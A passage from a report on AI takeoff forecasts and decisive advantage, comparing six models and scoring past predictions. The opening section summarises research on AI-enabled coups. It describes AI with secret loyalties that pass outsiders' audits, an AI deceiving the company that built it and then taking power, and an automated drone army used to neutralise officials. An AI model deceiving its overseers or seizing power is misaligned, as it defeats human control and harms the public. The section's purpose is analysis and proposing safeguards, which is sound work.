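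No company is close to the necessary monopoly either. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 put Google DeepMind's computing power at about 90% of OpenAI's, and Anthropic's at about 70%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to other users. Anthropic has committed about $900 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is close to the $1 trillion in Davidson's example, but Anthropic's money pays for data centres, which can't build more factories.

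Governments could also tax the company, regulate it, break it up or seize its assets. Davidson and colleagues warn that the usual methods might be too slow. Antitrust cases often take years, which is too long if the company needs only nine months, and in the United States a monopoly is legal if the company hasn't behaved anti-competitively. The company's chief executive could also lobby for delays and hide its size behind subsidiaries.

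A government that saw a threat to national security would probably not rely on a lawsuit. Factories on the necessary scale would be hard to hide. Davidson acknowledges that the government would have very strong reasons to intervene, since the company could convert its industrial power into military power. He thinks the company could succeed only if the government didn't intervene. In one scenario from *AI-Enabled Coups*, the government tries to break up such a company, and the company turns from peaceful growth to force when its chief executive has its robots build an army of small drones to neutralise officials.

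Taxing the company heavily would limit its wealth but could make it easier for a head of state to seize power, because a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be less accountable to its citizens. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to be less accountable in this way.

### What could stop the plotters

People could refuse to cooperate after a coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because of widespread discontent. He argues that this government needed people's cooperation to run the country, whereas future rulers could replace strikers with AI. They could do so only once AI and robots can do nearly all essential work, so plotters who acted earlier would still need people's cooperation.

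Davidson knows of no weapons manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup. He explains that manufacturers need soldiers to operate the weapons, and that several companies would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a company with a monopoly on frontier AI would not have to conspire with others.

He still thinks a company might find an automated army too hard to take over. Hundreds of different AI systems would run different equipment, and contractors and officers would check the designs for sabotage. Investigators might also discover a model's secret loyalty years later by running a new test on a stored copy. A president who openly demands loyalty avoids these problems, so the political route looks easier than the corporate one.

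Rival AI companies could check one another's systems for secret loyalties. An army could also let one company's AI control a robot while another company's AI could shut the robot down. Davidson agrees that two independent companies of similar ability would reduce the risk significantly. The leading companies are only a few months apart, so this protection is available now, but a fast takeoff could remove it. Having rival companies would also do little against a president who could get every company's AI to obey him.

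Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to obey the law and refuse to take part in a coup. But they warn that the law is often unclear in a constitutional crisis, and that a leader with better AI could search for legal arguments that the army's AI would accept. Strict obedience can also be dangerous. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that American independence was illegal. Davidson agreed that AI might enforce existing law too rigidly, and suggested that it could instead predict how reasonable judges would rule if they acted in good faith.

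AI might also have aims of its own. Filan argued that a company able to build an AI with hidden loyalties should worry that the AI was deceiving the company too. Davidson wasn't convinced, since the company could teach the AI to pass outsiders' tests while keeping more sophisticated tests for itself. Even if it wrongly trusted the AI, he argued, the coup might succeed, and the AI could take power from the plotters afterwards. He conceded that a company planning a coup would have to push its AI into the army faster than its rivals, and that fear of losing control might discourage it.

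To address all three risk factors, Davidson and colleagues propose that AI follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties, that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies use AI from several developers. Companies should log how people use their most powerful models, build security that even the chief executive can't bypass, and give independent auditors the deep access they need to look for hidden loyalties. In one experiment, the teams that could see a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team without that access did not. Companies should also share information and capabilities with auditors, legislators and other trusted outsiders, and governments should avoid merging AI development into one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. A powerful leader could undo some of these measures, but Davidson and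 colleagues expect many would-be plotters to try to seize power only if they happened to have an easy chance.

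## Where the models agree and differ, and how earlier forecasts fared

No single model covers every step from chips and algorithms to power over rivals. Four of the six main models estimate how fast AI will improve but don't include competitors. The other two compare a leader with its rivals but have to assume how fast AI will improve or the economy will grow.

| Model | Who leads | What it measures | Feedbacks | Diffusion | Physical production | Rivals' responses |
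|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Nobody; the world acts as one project | Years from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% | Software, chips, wider economy | None | Chips and machines limit growth | None |
| GATE | Nobody; one planner runs the world | Automation, investment, growth | Higher output pays for more chips and research | None | Adding chips quickly is costly; robots left out | None |
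| Software explosion models | One developer | Software efficiency | Software only | None | Fixed stock of chips | None |
| AI Futures Model | Leading AI company | Dates of capability milestones | Coding and research taste | None | Chip supply grows, without help from AI | None |
| Davidson's growth argument | Country or trading bloc | Share of world output | Output builds more AI workers, robots and factories | Main objection, outside the equation | Central | Refusing to trade; force set aside |
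| RAND model | Country or bloc | Income ratio | Technology, deployment, hardware | Fixed catch-up rates | Chips, data centres, electricity | Cutting off supplies, closing markets |

In all six models, progress can lead to further progress, but the models share authors and inputs, so their agreement is weak evidence. Davidson wrote or co-wrote the Full Takeoff Model, the main estimates of a software explosion and the growth argument. The Full Takeoff Model and GATE both take the compute needed for AGI from Bio Anchors. Sytsma used Eth and Davidson's estimate of software progress to set the top of the range for self-improving technology in RAND's model. If that estimate is too high, several models are wrong in the same direction. The AI Futures Model is more independent on one point because it estimates the compute requirement from tests of AI rather than from the brain.

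The models differ in which feedback loops they include. If the software loop fades, progress slows in the software explosion models, while in the Full Takeoff Model better chips and a richer economy can keep it accelerating. The AI Futures Project's forecasters correct for the missing loops by hand. Brendan Halstead, for example, thinks faster chip production would make a takeoff of more than five years quite unlikely. As Lifland and colleagues explain, he therefore capped each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability. In a quarter of the simulations he also set a minimum of six months, in case the model left out some delay.

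Davidson and Houlden and the AI Futures Project model the same loop but track different quantities. Davidson and Houlden track software efficiency, while the AI Futures Project tracks research taste because it expects better taste to drive most of any software explosion.

### A six-month lead in three models

The value of a six-month lead depends on the model. The calculations below are illustrations, and each simplifies the model it uses.

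In Davidson's median simulation, AI takes 2.9 years to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them, so a six-month lead averages about 14 percentage points. When the leader could automate 60% of tasks, a rival six months behind could automate about 46%. In the fastest tenth of simulations, the transition takes 0.8 years or less and a six-month lead averages at least 50 points. The leader could then automate 90% of tasks while its rival could automate 40%. In the slowest tenth, the transition takes 12.5 years or more and the same lead averages about 3 points at most. Progress accelerates in the model, so the gap would probably be smaller than average at the start and larger near the end.

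In RAND's model, the lead is a ratio that grows or shrinks over time. Suppose the leader has an average head start in technology for six months, which creates a gap of 0.25 in logarithms and makes its technology 28% better. If technology feedback is the only force at work, then

gap after t years = 0.25 × e^(λx × t).

A 100-fold gap is 4.6 in natural logarithms. The leader reaches it in about 6 years if λx is 0.5 and in about 29 years, longer than the 20 years Sytsma simulated, if λx is 0.1. If λx is −0.14, the logarithmic gap halves every five years, and the leader's technology is only 13% better after five years.

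A larger initial gap helps the leader less than a higher λx does. If a six-month lead made the leader's technology twice as good instead of 28% better, the leader would reach a 100-fold gap in about 4 years at a λx of 0.5 and 19 years at 0.1.

In Davidson's growth argument, a lead matters only if it lifts the leader above half of world output. Suppose all other countries follow the leader's path six months later. At today's 3% growth, the lead makes the leader's economy 1.5% larger relative to the others, so the leader passes half only if its share without the lead would have been at least 49.6%. If automated economies double every year, six months multiplies the leader's relative size by 1.4, and a share of about 41% is enough. The United States, with about a quarter of world output, would have to triple its economy in those six months, which means doubling about every four months. That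 is three times as fast as Binder estimates for an automated economy with present technology.

The pace of progress is much more uncertain than the length of the lead. Estimates of the American lead over China range from three to nine months, a factor of three, while a six-month lead is worth more than 15 times as many percentage points in Davidson's fast simulations as in his slow ones.

### How the forecast dates moved

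The Full Takeoff Model's median year for AGI was 2043 when Davidson published it, though the AI Futures Project gives the original median as 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and that newer data bring the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Sarma and colleagues cite another update of compute-based models that gives dates around 2030. GATE's median settings give 2034.

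New data on the inputs alone moved the Full Takeoff Model's date by more than a decade. The model's median takeoff estimate of 2.9 years is probably also too long. Effective compute is growing faster than the model assumed, so it should cross the gap sooner unless the gap is larger than Davidson thought.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later, then earlier. The model it published with AI 2027 in April 2025 predicted a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in 2027 or 2028. Its December 2025 model gave 2032. The project estimated that, overall, its forecast of full coding automation had moved three to five years later. The forecasters' own medians for the Automated Coder then moved earlier.

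| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In August, Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, would arrive before 2029. By November, he and his colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

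The December shift came mostly from changes to the model and partly from new evidence. In particular, the project lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding. METR's report on Anthropic then suggested that this speed-up was already large. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speed-up was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, which they had come to regard as too fast. If METR is right, the December revision moved this part of the forecast in the wrong direction. But METR's range is wide. At the low end, Anthropic's overall progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.24 times.

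Forecasters who work together and use the same model can still disagree widely. In August, Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range was June 2027 to October 2070.

The August update also redefined the forecast dates to assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The project's earlier notes had implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some forecasters had assumed there would be none. Anthropic's six-week training delay barely affects the dates, but a long pause would make it impossible to tell whether they were right.

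### Eighteen months of scored forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that a reader would have done well to expect what company leaders predicted for the next six months to take six to 18 months.

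| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
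| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualized revenue | AI 2027: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were already higher than most. The worst misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous and carry a $1 million prize each. Their median answer was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. Experts had disagreed widely about such problems in a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe. A quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI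 would solve one by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%.

Todd gives two main reasons why his early forecasts were too low. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so progress can be rapid even while scores are low.

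Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or total economic output by now. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may have been too high.

Shorter-term forecasts also did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, forecasters expected 62% and AI scored 82%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, they expected 60% and the corrected result was 72.6%. These errors are in the same direction as Todd's but much smaller.

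Todd's examples are also not independent tests, because a single speed-up in AI progress can make forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue all too low. The largest errors were on problems whose answers can be checked, where AI has advanced especially fast. Cautious forecasts did prove too low over these 18 months. The results are much weaker evidence about the economic models, because AI's effects on output and employment have so far been small, as most forecasters expected.

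### Predictions about rivals

The AI 2027 scenario is especially useful here because it includes predictions about competition between countries. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. For example, if something takes 12 months in the scenario but 16 months in reality, the real pace is 75% of the scenario's.

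In February the scenario's writers graded their own predictions, which were specific enough to check, and estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The result depended on how they combined the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August, with more data, they estimated 70% to 90%.

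How much AI sped up AI research was one of the measures furthest behind schedule in August. Three months later, METR's report implied that it was five months ahead. Such a large swing probably reflects better measurement as well as real progress, and it shows how little anyone knew about the most important input to the takeoff models.

The scenario was fairly accurate in putting the best Chinese models about six months behind the leading American ones. In August, Lifland and colleagues cited a measured gap of about four months, though they suspected the true gap was larger because no Chinese model seemed to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. They also thought the scenario's figure of 12% for China's share of computing power was still reasonable.

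The scenario was less accurate about how governments, companies and the public would respond. In it, China has merged its AI projects and made acquiring chips a high priority by mid-2026, but Lifland and colleagues had seen no sign of this. They also doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic was secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, as the scenario's leading American company is, since neither was yet secure against AI agents. Their largest numerical error was in forecasting public attention to AI.

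A few predictions from one scenario are a limited track record, but the errors were in an area that most of the quantitative models leave out. A model could estimate the gap between two countries correctly and still be wrong about who wins, because the country that is behind might respond earlier, later or more forcefully than expected.

### Gaps in the methods

Forecasters can also disagree because they are predicting different things. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when an AI with a given ability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power. American manufacturing became more productive two to four decades after factories began adopting electricity. AI may spread much faster, but someone who correctly forecasts its abilities could still be wrong about when it will change the economy.

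The wording of a question can change forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which may sound like almost the same milestone, was 2116.

Modest changes to the brain-based estimates in Cotra's model can move its forecast date by decades. Because the influential models lack independent validation, Sarma and colleagues recommend that outside researchers challenge their main assumptions, publish how sensitive the results are, and compare predictions with outcomes as evidence arrives. They also want forecasts of how the outcome would change under different policies, because a government can't learn from a date alone what its decisions would achieve. The AI Futures Project's estimates of what training delays would accomplish are an early example of such forecasts.

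People who forecast short-term events well may not forecast unprecedented ones well. In a tournament on risks to human survival, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion.

So far, people have tested forecasts of capability, revenue and the distance between competitors, but not forecasts of decisive advantage. Even the length of a takeoff will be hard to check because, as Davidson acknowledges, it will be difficult to measure what share of cognitive tasks AI can perform. People may never agree on when AI passed 20%, the point from which he measures takeoff.

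A decisive advantage is even harder to observe, because a country could have one without using it. A widening income gap wouldn't prove that the leader had a decisive advantage, since the follower might still catch up.

Researchers could test some of the assumptions years before any country could be 100 times as rich as its rival. Sytsma suggests monitoring how quickly countries adopt AI, how much they invest in hardware, and how much wider use improves the AI. The last of these is β in RAND's model, one of the inputs without a precedent. Measuring it would narrow the range of the model's results.
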